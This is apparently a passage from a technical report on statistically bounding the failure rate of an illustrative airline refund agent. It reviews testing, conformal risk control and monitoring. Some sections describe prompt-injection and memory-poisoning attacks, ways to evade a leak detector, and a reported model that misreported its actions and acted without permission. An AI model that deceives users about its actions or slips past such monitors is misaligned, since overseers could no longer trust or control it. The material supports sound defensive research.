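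Littlewood and Strigini reject two opposite conclusions that people have drawn from the 1993 argument. Some engineers think that failure probabilities for design errors are a dangerous temptation to self-delusion and that everyone should concentrate on better practices. Others argue that since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators are right to certify systems without such a demonstration. But deciding which practices give better assurance requires arguing that systems built with them are less likely to fail, which is already an argument about probability.

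They also deny having set a universal limit, although other writers often credit them with one of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. How low a failure rate anyone can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. The 1993 argument is therefore no reason to doubt that the airline can establish an overpayment rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but it does rule out claiming a rate of one in a billion from testing alone.

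### What prior evidence buys

The airline usually has some evidence about its agent before the test begins, such as a proof that parts of the surrounding code are correct or a year of operating a similar agent. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. An assessor uses the earlier evidence to give each possible failure probability a weight (the prior), then increases the weight of those that make the test results more likely. A 95% Bayesian confidence is a degree of belief in the claim itself, unlike the 95% confidence of a zero-failure test.

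Conservative Bayesian inference does not require an assessor to justify a weight for every possible failure probability, which few people can do. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains the basic version, in which the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. The method considers every prior consistent with this statement and uses the one that least supports the claim.

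Suppose the airline wants to show that p is at most b = 1 in 1,000, and its developers aimed for ε = 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, a good agent only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, because these two agents are the hardest to tell apart in a clean test. After n clean trials, the confidence that p is within the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

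The table shows how many clean trials raise this to 95%:

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Strong prior evidence shortens the test, but claims of very low failure rates still require many trials. Suppose an airline is already 90% confident that its agent meets a goal of 1 failure in 10 million. To support a claim that the failure rate is below a limit of 1 in a million, it still needs about 830,000 trials without a failure, or 83 days of traffic. The airline must also justify its 90% confidence, and a good record with last year's model is weak support if the new model behaves differently.

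A failure can undo most of this benefit. Suppose the airline has 90% prior confidence that its agent meets the goal, and one trial fails. If the agents that meet the goal include one that never fails, the worst-case prior can put the whole 90% on that agent. The failure rules it out, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no number of further clean trials will restore it.

The airline can prevent this by assuming a minimum failure probability. If it assumes that the agent fails on at least one in a million requests on average, a test with one failure needs about 7,660 trials instead of 830. Salako and Zhao also conclude that each additional failure greatly increases the testing required.

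### When trials are not independent

All these calculations are too optimistic if trials tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the airline draws 100 requests from its traffic, runs each one 30 times, and gets 3,000 clean runs. It then claims a limit of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always fails on the same 1% of requests, ten times the claimed limit, would still produce this result 37% of the time, because that is the chance that the 100 requests include none of those it fails on.

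Repeating the same test can add little information. On ContractBench, with the temperature at zero, 86.6% of the 733 model-task combinations that Wang and colleagues examined had the same result in every run. The airline should therefore draw a new request for each trial. Even then, failures can cluster in time, as when a corrupted fare table causes errors for a whole afternoon.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model such clusters with two numbers. One is the overall failure probability x, and the other is the probability λ that a failure follows another failure. The chance of n clean trials in a row is

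(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If trials are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, with long clean stretches between them. The airline would then need about 29,900 clean trials to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, ten times as many as if the trials were independent. If λ is 1, the trials either all succeed or all fail, so any number of clean trials provides only as much evidence as one.

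An assessor doesn't know λ either. In the conservative method, she states how confident she is that the trials are independent, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with that confidence. Salako and Zhao find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, failure-free results will eventually reduce it.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the airline initially considers three possibilities:

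- There is a 90% chance that the agent fails independently once in 10,000 requests, which is within the limit.
- There is a 9% chance that it fails independently once in 1,000 requests. For this example, that is just too often.
- There is a 1% chance that it fails once in 1,000 requests and all the trials succeed or fail together.

The airline's confidence that the agent is within the limit then changes as follows:

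| Clean trials | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 98% |
| 30,000 | 82% |
| 50,000 | 38% |

The early trials nearly rule out the 9% possibility. But even the good agent should fail about five times in 50,000 trials. A run of that length with no failures suggests that something is wrong with the test, for example that every trial used the same cached reply.

A less cautious assessor would conclude that the agent is better than expected, which is reasonable if she had evidence for it beforehand. The example is pessimistic because it excludes that possibility. Under the conservative method, the assessor doesn't count an explanation in the agent's favor unless she can support it.

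A few isolated failures can even give more confidence than none, because they show that the trials don't all succeed or fail together. Assuming that trials are independent does little harm in some of the cases Salako and Zhao study, but in their nuclear-plant example it can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The airline can check for clusters of failures by spreading its trials over several weeks and restarting the agent between trials.

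### Forecasting from near misses

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a clean trial came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request produces the unwanted behavior, for example by sampling many replies to the same request and counting the bad ones. It then uses the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest requests will be in a much larger deployment.

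The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maxima. Let Q(n) be the probability of failure that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues transform it to a score,

score = −ln(−ln Q(n))

and assume that for large n the score rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it.

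Suppose the airline samples many replies to each of 1,000 requests. One request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing an overpayment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. For this example, two points are enough to draw the line:

| One request in | −ln Q(n) | Failure probability Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
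| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | Forecast |

On this line, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold. The airline should expect about one request a day to have at least a 4.6% chance of an overpayment, and one every ten days to have at least a 12.9% chance. The airline could learn this from a test in which no request failed more than about 1% of the time.

The researchers tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which takes less compute than repeated sampling. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000.

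Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors were small in absolute terms. The method also underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, but a valid 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. The forecasts come without a margin of error, so they aren't bounds.

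A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to what the airline needs, because it sampled complete replies and checked whether they contained a key piece of the instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but the researchers left out the substances for which the model readily gave harmful replies.

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and that their deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. The straight line may not continue beyond that size. A small test can also miss an unusual type of request. If none of the airline's 1,000 requests involves a group booking, the forecast won't include the risk from group bookings.

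### Making rare failures common

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute if a bad reply appears only once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed with importance sampling: they sample from an altered model that often produces bad replies, then correct for the alteration.

They start by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. Adding the difference to its activity while it writes makes unsafe replies more likely. For each sampled reply, they calculate a weight:

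weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimate is the total weight of the bad replies divided by the number of samples. Suppose there is only one possible bad reply, with a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 20% in the altered one. Its weight is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 samples from the altered model, it appears about 100 times, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the correct probability. The same number of samples from the original model would probably contain no bad replies.

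Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates of the chance of a harmful reply generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The experiment also showed that checking only one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

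Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. The probability for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will respond when customers phrase the request differently.

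The lowest estimates are also hard to verify. One was 5 × 10⁻¹², but even if all 10,000 ordinary samples are harmless, the true probability could be as high as 3 in 10,000. Importance sampling is correct on average if the altered model can produce every reply the original can. But if the altered model rarely produces one type of bad reply, most sets of samples will miss that type and the estimate will usually be too low.

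Angell and colleagues tested whether they could predict risk on new requests. They split their rewritten requests at random and used 30% to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because nearly every request in the larger group was a rewording of one in the smaller group. An airline whose customers ask about something new would have no similar requests to base its prediction on.

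### From single replies to whole traces

Neither study tested an agent that uses tools. Jones and colleagues forecast what they call misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, but the model only chose between two written answers. They caution that it might behave differently when it can respond freely. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They give a formula for longer conversations but haven't tested it.

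Forecasting from near misses should be the easier method to transfer, because it only needs repeated runs and an oracle. The airline could restore its test database before each run and use the refund contracts to detect overpayments, which would be more reliable than searching a reply for keywords. It would also have to vary the tool faults between runs, or it would measure only the risk from the model's sampling and miss failures such as a second refund after a time-out.

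The cost is a bigger obstacle. Running 1,000 requests 500 times each takes 500,000 runs and costs about $160,000 at the earlier price. If the airline spent the same money on 500,000 different requests and saw no failures, it would have a 95% upper limit on its failure rate of about 6 in a million. The repeated runs would help it find and fix its riskiest requests, but they wouldn't give it such a limit. The airline could reduce the cost by stopping early on requests that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

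Importance sampling is harder to transfer. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which an airline that rents a commercial model doesn't have. The importance weights also become less reliable over a long trace, because the weight of a trace is the product of the weights of its replies. If each reply's weight is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the weight of a six-reply trace can be off by a factor of 64. For 50 replies, the factor is about 10¹⁵, so a few traces could determine the whole estimate.

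An operator with an open model could apply the method to a single decision instead. For example, the airline could stop the trace just before the agent calls pay_refund and estimate how often the model would propose $420 rather than $360. The result would apply only to that conversation and booking record. To get a failure probability for all refunds, the airline would have to repeat the estimate at many such points sampled from real traces.

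## Statistical control of risk by abstaining

If testing shows that the agent fails too often, the airline doesn't have to wait for a better model. It can let the agent handle only the requests it will probably get right and give the rest to a person. To do this, it needs a confidence score for each request and a threshold below which the agent abstains. The $1,000 approval threshold discussed earlier was a figure that someone picked, whereas the methods here calculate a threshold from past mistakes. (The airline's figures are still illustrative.)

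### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which dates from 2022, sets the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect n past cases in which the airline knows whether the agent's decision was right, and record the confidence score for each. This is the calibration set.
2. Define a loss between 0 and 1. Here, the loss is 1 if the agent acts and is wrong, and 0 if it acts correctly or abstains.
3. For each possible threshold, add up the losses the agent would have caused by acting only on cases at or above it. The adjusted average is (total loss + 1) / (n + 1).
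4. Choose the lowest threshold whose adjusted average is no higher than the target α. The agent then acts on requests that score at or above it and abstains on the others.

Suppose the airline wants the agent to misjudge at most 20% of compensation requests, and it has nine past cases:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
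| Decision | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

It tries five thresholds:

| Threshold | Cases the agent handles | Wrong decisions | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 1/10 = 10% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 2/10 = 20% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1 | 2/10 = 20% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 3/10 = 30% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 4/10 = 40% |

The lowest acceptable threshold is 0.7. The 20% target covers all requests, including those on which the agent abstains, so an agent that abstained on 80% of requests and got the rest wrong would still meet it.

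*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee for agents. The expected loss on the next case is at most α if the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that changing their order would not change their joint probabilities. The airline must also fix the scoring method and the list of possible thresholds before it calibrates, and loosening the threshold must never reduce the loss on any case.

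The rule works because its threshold is never lower than the one the airline would choose if it could also see the next case. The airline would then choose the lowest threshold whose ordinary average loss over all ten cases is at most 20%. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the ten, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 20%. Since the airline can't see the next case, the rule counts it as a loss of 1, the worst possible. This can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged, and a higher threshold never adds losses.

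Even with no errors in a calibration set of n cases, the adjusted average is 1/(n + 1), so nine cases can't support a target below 10%. A target of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. A zero-failure test of the same 0.1% limit at 95% confidence requires 2,995.

Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate averaged over future requests and over all the calibration sets the airline might have collected. With 99 cases and a target of 1%, the rule sets the threshold just above the agent's most confident mistake. If the scores are finely graded and the agent would make many mistakes without a threshold, about 37% of calibration sets give a true error rate above 1%, and about 5% give one above 3%. The other sets give lower rates, which keeps the average at 1%. The airline has only one calibration set and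 can't tell from the rule whether that set gives a true error rate above 1%.

The loss can also be an amount of money if it has a maximum B. The adjusted average is then (total loss + B) / (n + 1). Suppose code caps any overpayment at $5,010 and the airline wants an average overpayment of at most $0.60 per request. The airline then needs at least 8,349 calibration cases, even if none contains an overpayment.

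### How much the agent must refuse

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) derives a minimum refusal rate that applies to any method of choosing when to abstain. Its target is stricter than the one in the example above because it limits the average loss among the requests the agent handles.

Let μ be the average loss if the agent handles everything, M the largest possible loss, and p the share of requests it handles. The handled requests contribute at most αp to the overall average. The refused ones would have contributed at most M(1 − p). Therefore

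μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

and rearranging gives

share refused = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

If the agent would get 10% of requests wrong, the target is 1% and the largest loss is 1, it must refuse at least 0.09/0.99 of requests, or about 9.1%. At the airline, that is 909 requests a day. The agent would then handle the other 9,091 and get 91 of them wrong.

This minimum is achievable only if every refused request is one that the agent would have got wrong. A less accurate confidence score also sends good requests to staff:

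| Confidence score | Requests refused | Errors avoided | Requests handled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 909 | 909 | 9,091 | 91 |
| Good | 2,000 | 920 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Weak | 5,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Useless | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the score is unrelated to whether the agent is right, so any group of requests selected by score has the same 10% error rate as the whole. The agent can therefore meet the target only by refusing every request.

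Kotte compared several scores on tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text. A value of 0.5 means a score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A score based on how strongly the model preferred its chosen tokens to the runners-up reached only 0.49–0.62 on seven of eight datasets. The best general-purpose score, the share of ten repeated answers that agreed with the original, reached 0.60–0.82 but requires ten extra replies per request.

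With targets of 5–20%, the most successful of Kotte's three calculations produced an acceptable threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Kotte's guarantee is harder to obtain than the basic conformal one because it must hold for at least 90% of calibration sets. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so its minimum refusal rate would be lower, but it would still need a score that identifies its remaining errors.

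### When an average hides the wrong payee

A tool call contains several values, and a limit on their average error rate can allow frequent errors in the most important one. Suppose each of the airline's refunds has eight values, including the payee account. At 1,200 refunds a day, the agent fills in 9,600 values, so a 1% limit allows 96 errors. If all 96 are in the payee account, 8% of refunds go to the wrong account while the agent stays within the limit.

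*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if one type of field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall error limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p in that type. The paper studies attacks in which text from an email or web page changes a field against the user's wishes. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for such attacks, a method with a 10% overall limit let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but it let through every attacked field that named a recipient or account.

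The method applies conformal risk control separately to each role a field can have, such as target (the recipient or account), credential, command or content. A detector scores how closely a value resembles untrusted text compared with the user's own request. Each role has its own risk limit and score threshold. If a value's score exceeds the threshold for its role, the software replaces the value with a trusted one, or abstains if there is none.

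In recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method kept violations in the target field between 0.0% and 0.3%, below the 1% limit. In a broader comparison, though, the share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% without protection to 25.2% when the software could substitute trusted values, and to 9.9% when it had to reject the call. The method also changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields.

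Much of the benefit came from setting a separate threshold for each role. With a 2% limit, both conformal and ordinary fixed thresholds set this way met the limit in all eight tests on new models or attacks. The conformal calculation became useful when the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions. It then met the limit in 97.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% for fixed thresholds.

Rare roles are still a problem because a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration fields. No calibration set had more than 22 credentials, so the researchers combined credentials with targets and commands, which are more common. The combined limit is also an average, so errors in credentials could be frequent even when the limit is met.

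The limit also depends on how common attacks are. In the test data, attackers tried to influence 85–94% of target fields. If they tried to influence only 1% of the airline's payee fields, the airline could meet a 1% limit even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that calibrates only on attacked fields, so its limit doesn't depend on the number of attacks. Neither version covers the choice of tool, missing actions or the order of calls. For example, if a customer only asks about a price and the agent cancels her trip, every field in the cancellation call could still be correct.

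### Harm from several harmless steps

Checks on single actions can miss harm that results from several actions together. Suppose the airline's agent reads a passport number to confirm a booking, copies it into a note and later emails the note to a hotel. The agent is allowed to read passport numbers and to email notes, but together these steps disclose the number.

Counting harmful steps can also hide how many tasks involve harm. If an agent sends one email that leaks data during every 20-step task, only 5% of its steps are harmful, so it satisfies a 5% limit per step even though every task involves a leak.

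Yu and colleagues therefore apply the limit to the whole task. Before each tool call, a program gives the proposed call a risk score, and a gate stops the agent if the score exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if any harm from a predefined list occurs before the gate stops the agent, and 0 otherwise. To choose the threshold, they replay recorded runs, find where each threshold would have stopped the agent, and apply the conformal rule to the resulting losses. Only the tasks have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a task can depend on one another in any way.

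They tested this on AgentDojo, another benchmark for hidden instructions, using 984 recorded runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models. They randomly split the runs into equal calibration and test sets 200 times. A comparison method calibrated on the share of harmful steps kept that share within its limit, but at three of the four settings shown it left as many harmful tasks as no protection (13.3% in two and 22.5% in the third). The methods calibrated on whole tasks kept the average share of harmful tasks within every limit shown, but at strict limits they stopped almost every task, especially with the newer model, Qwen3-14B.

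The researchers also tried to reduce unnecessary stops. Their full system, G-CARB, traces connections between records and gives the scoring program only the records that link private data to the proposed call. At limits of 5% and 10%, this roughly halved the number of records to score and let the agent finish more tasks. However, choosing records at random worked almost as well, so most of the gain on AgentDojo came from scoring fewer records. The connections mattered more in examples the researchers built to contain both a leak and unrelated work.

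G-CARB finds connections through shared identifiers, declared links or exact copies of text. Its protection disappeared when the researchers removed these clues from their constructed examples, so an agent that wrote the passport number out in words might evade it. The list of harms has the same limitation as any written specification. Nobody independently checked how often the software recorded a harm wrongly.

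### When conditions change

A threshold calibrated on one kind of request may not work on another. Kotte tested this by calibrating models on one dataset and using them on another, for example finding names in news articles and then in social media posts. With a target of 10%, the fixed threshold failed on 14 of 16 such transfers. In the other two, the models answered almost nothing.

These tests were severe because the average loss on the new data was 40–84%. Any method that met the target would have had to refuse at least a third of the inputs in the easiest case and at least 82% in the hardest.

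Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each result. It also missed the target on 14 transfers, at each of seven adjustment speeds. But the paper's formula appears to adjust the threshold in the wrong direction. After a wrong answer, it lowers the confidence required for the next one, so the model answers more often. This may explain why the method refused at most 10% of inputs on eight transfers where the average loss was 45–75%. Correcting the formula wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the method controls errors as a share of all inputs, including those the model refuses. If it kept errors at 10% of inputs while the model answered only half of the inputs, 20% of the answers would be wrong.

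A third method, a monitor that was given the correct result for every input, including those it refused, had no violations on the 16 transfers. In other tests where the target was achievable, it released 65–97% of answers. Because a monitor can avoid violations by refusing everything, these figures don't show that it was useful on the 16 transfers.

Kotte argues that a monitor needs this full feedback if conditions can change arbitrarily. If the monitor gets feedback only on the answers it releases, an adversary could make the first released answer wrong, giving an error rate of 100%, so only a monitor that releases nothing is safe. However, the same argument applies to a monitor with full feedback, which also has to release or withhold each answer before it gets feedback on that answer.

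Kotte's theorem limits the average risk of all past inputs above a given confidence threshold, including those whose answers the monitor observed but did not release. That average can be low even when the released answers are wrong. Suppose the monitor has observed 1,000 answers with 20 errors and must keep the average at least five percentage points below a 10% limit. If every answer were wrong from the moment the monitor started releasing them, it would release 32 wrong answers in a row before the average rose enough to stop it.

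### Checking the error rate continuously

The airline will want to check the error rate repeatedly and act on the results. An ordinary 95% limit isn't valid for this, because each check gives a bad agent another chance to pass, just as extending a failed zero-failure test does. Anytime-valid methods provide limits that hold at all checks simultaneously, however many there are.

These methods work like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the agent's error rate is below 10%. Each correct answer multiplies her money by 1.05, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.55. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

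0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so she can't expect to make a profit. If the rate is higher, she should expect to lose money. The chance that she ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long she plays. If she does reach $20, the airline can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. She needs 62 correct answers in a row to get there, and each wrong answer costs her the gains from about 12 correct ones. With bets of the same size, a 1% limit would take about 600 correct answers in a row.

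*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses such bets to decide when a model may release its answers. The system tests 15 confidence thresholds at once, requiring larger winnings to allow for the number of tests, and uses the loosest threshold that has passed. With a stated probability, the error rate among released answers never exceeds α plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released.

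The margin can be large. The theorem doesn't give values for two constants in its formula, but if both were 1 and the drift allowance were zero, the margin at 90% confidence would be about 26 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2.4 points after 10,000. The researchers also allowed for the margin when counting violations in one test on mathematics problems, so the running error rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 released answers without counting as a violation, although the target was 40%.

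Khosravi and Huo tested their system on 16 adversarial cases, which presented medical or mathematics questions in orders chosen to be difficult. They ran each case ten times. The table compares three of the ten methods:

| Method | Cases with a violation | Cases in which it refused everything |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Fixed conformal threshold | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
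| Answer everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The abstract claims that the system avoids both violations and total refusal in every case, but the paper's results contradict this. The average error rate of 3.2% is also misleadingly low, because a case with no released answers counts as 0%. In the seven cases where the system released any answers, the average was about 7.3%.

The system also refused every question in 15 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and target in the main experiment. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time. By Kotte's formula, the system had to refuse at least 24% of questions to meet a 10% target, but it refused all of them. Refusing everything is still safer than releasing answers without evidence, and the system released a useful share at looser targets. With a target of 20%, it released 39.4% of MedQA answers, and 11.4% of those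 were wrong.

The guarantee also assumes that a threshold stays safe once approved. The basic system never withdraws approval, so it wouldn't react if the model suddenly got worse. Another version restarts at fixed intervals and each time needs 100–400 rounds of new evidence before it can release answers.

### Prompt and correct feedback

These monitors need feedback on which decisions were right. Conformal Selective Acting normally checks every proposed answer, including those it withholds. If it checked only released answers, it couldn't gather evidence for loosening its threshold, and without earlier calibration it would never release anything. Checking a random sample keeps the guarantee but takes longer. If the airline checked one request in ten, it might need up to ten times as many requests to approve a threshold.

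Khosravi and Huo assume a program that always judges correctly. If the airline can run such a program on refund amounts before payment, it can block every wrong amount and doesn't need a statistical limit. Statistical control is more useful when someone can judge the decision only later or at some expense. For example, staff could review whether a customer had really asked for compensation.

Slow feedback weakens the protection. If reviews take a week, the agent handles 70,000 requests before the first review of a new fault comes back. Complaints can't replace reviews, because a customer who believes a misleading explanation won't report it, and the monitor would then count that explanation as correct.

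### Limits for decisions and limits for tasks

Most of these results concern single decisions. Kotte and Khosravi and Huo tested individual answers, and Rahman and colleagues limit errors in individual fields. An airline could use their methods for a decision such as whether to pay compensation. But limits on single decisions don't easily combine into a limit for a whole task. Adding up the error probabilities, as for a chain of agents, works only if each limit still holds in the situations that earlier decisions create. A wrong booking number in the first step, for example, can make every later step unusual.

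Yu and colleagues come closest to a risk limit for an agent, because their method counts each whole task as one unit. If the airline's past and future requests are exchangeable, the airline could use this method to limit the average share of requests in which a listed harm occurs. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would need at least 9,999 recorded requests, and staff or software would have to judge whether a listed harm occurred in each.

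The replayed runs must also match what the agent would do in use, which requires that the gate send the agent no messages before stopping it. If the gate sent warnings or prompts to retry, the agent might act differently, and the airline would have to collect new runs that include those messages.

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. Suppose the gate lets the agent cancel a customer's trip but stops it before it pays the refund, leaving her with neither the trip nor the money. If the airline counts this as a loss, a looser threshold could reduce the loss by letting the agent finish. This violates the condition that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss. The airline could avoid this by treating the cancellation and refund as one action and running the gate before it. If the agent then abstained, the customer would still have her booking.

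## Whether a bound holds after deployment

Every limit the airline has obtained so far depends on conditions that held when someone proved, tested or calibrated it. Deployment can change those conditions without anyone noticing. (The airline and its figures are still illustrative.)

| Condition | Methods that rely on it | How the airline could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its settings stay the same | Testing, abstention | The provider replaces the model |
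| The tools' results keep their meaning | Verified plans, monitors, testing | The fare service starts reporting fees per passenger instead of per booking |
| Requests come from the same mix | Testing, abstention | The agent opens to customers after a trial with staff |
| Nobody exploits the agent's weaknesses | Testing, abstention, detectors with measured miss rates | A trick that works spreads online |
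| Failures don't share a cause | Zero-failure tests, redundant checks | Every copy of the agent reads the same corrupted fare table |
| Every harmful action passes through the check | Monitors, caps | The harm is in a chat reply, not a payment |
| The agent can't get out of its environment | Monitors, caps, simulated tests | It reaches a system that nobody meant it to reach |

Limits that code enforces outside the model still hold after more of these changes than limits estimated from the agent's behavior. For example, the $500,000 daily cap on refunds still holds if the model or the mix of requests changes. A failure rate measured in tests depends on six of the seven conditions.

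### New models and changed tools

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new version was worse in two respects. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

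If an airline upgraded to such a model, its agent could cancel trips when customers had only asked about the price. The airline could not predict this from a limit measured on the previous version. OpenAI found the problems because it tested the new version before releasing it, and the airline would likewise have to test how the new version handles refunds before deploying it.

Model upgrades also disrupt agents already in use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams about their agents for *Measuring Agents in Production*. One team keeps old models running alongside new ones because an agent's prompts and tests become tied to a particular model's behavior.

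Vinay warns that even when the model stays the same, a change in the settings used to run it can make stable behavior regress. Operators who save money by shortening the context, reusing stored replies or falling back on a weaker model can also reduce accuracy without triggering an alert. The airline's record of what it tested therefore has to include these settings as well as the model's name.

The effects of changed tools are harder to document. Vinay lists altered interfaces and data types among the causes of failure and notes that engineers often blame the model for these failures, but doesn't measure how common they are. In the closest measurement, the comparison mentioned earlier, changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with changes to field names and formats, but those changes didn't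 alter the meaning of the data.

A proved bound, like a tested one, can fail after deployment if the meaning of an input changes. Suppose the fare service starts reporting the $60 fee per passenger instead of per booking. For a booking of four people, the airline's code still subtracts $60 when it should subtract $240, so it refunds $180 too much. The monitor approves the refund because the amount matches the formula.

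### Different users and hostile users

Companies often try an agent on their own staff before customers use it. In the production survey, employees made up 52% of the users of deployed agents and outside customers 40%. The interviewed teams said they started internally because errors do less damage there and experts are nearby to catch them. But employees know the company's products and vocabulary, so a failure rate measured on them may not apply to customers. One team that builds voice agents found standard benchmarks unworkable because it customizes the tools and dialogue for every client.

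OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those in deployment. In Kotte's transfer tests, which measured the effect of such a mismatch, a threshold calibrated on one dataset missed its target on 14 of 16 others.

Hostile users are a more serious problem because they look for requests that make the agent fail. Suppose some wording always gets an unjustified refund, but no customer has tried it yet. The airline could complete 30,000 trials without a failure and claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If the wording then spread online and customers used it in 200 of the next day's 10,000 requests, 2% of requests would fail, which is 200 times the claimed limit.

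An attack can also affect other customers. Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone who can only send an agent messages can plant entries in its memory that steer its later actions (reported in Pan and colleagues' reliability-engineering review). A test that treats each request as a separate trial would miss this, because the harmful message and the wrong refund could be days apart.

In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, which gives attackers a reason to target them. The interviewed teams still put correctness ahead of security, and relied mainly on design choices such as read-only access to keep their systems safe.

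### One fault in every copy

All copies of the airline's agent run the same program, so one mistake can appear in all of them at once. When a call-center employee misunderstands a fare rule, her colleagues may still apply it correctly. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. They also cite evidence that unauthorized actions become more common as agents pass work down longer chains, even when more tasks get finished.

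The clearest field measurement of clustering comes from the Californian self-driving cars discussed earlier. If disengagements happened independently, at a rate that changed smoothly over time, the monthly counts would vary by a predictable amount. The counts for Cruise and Zoox varied by about 1.1 times that amount, which is close to what independent disengagements would produce. The ratio was 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI. At a ratio of 2, a count of failures is as informative as a count of half as many independent failures. Changes in routes or the fleet could explain the extra variation.

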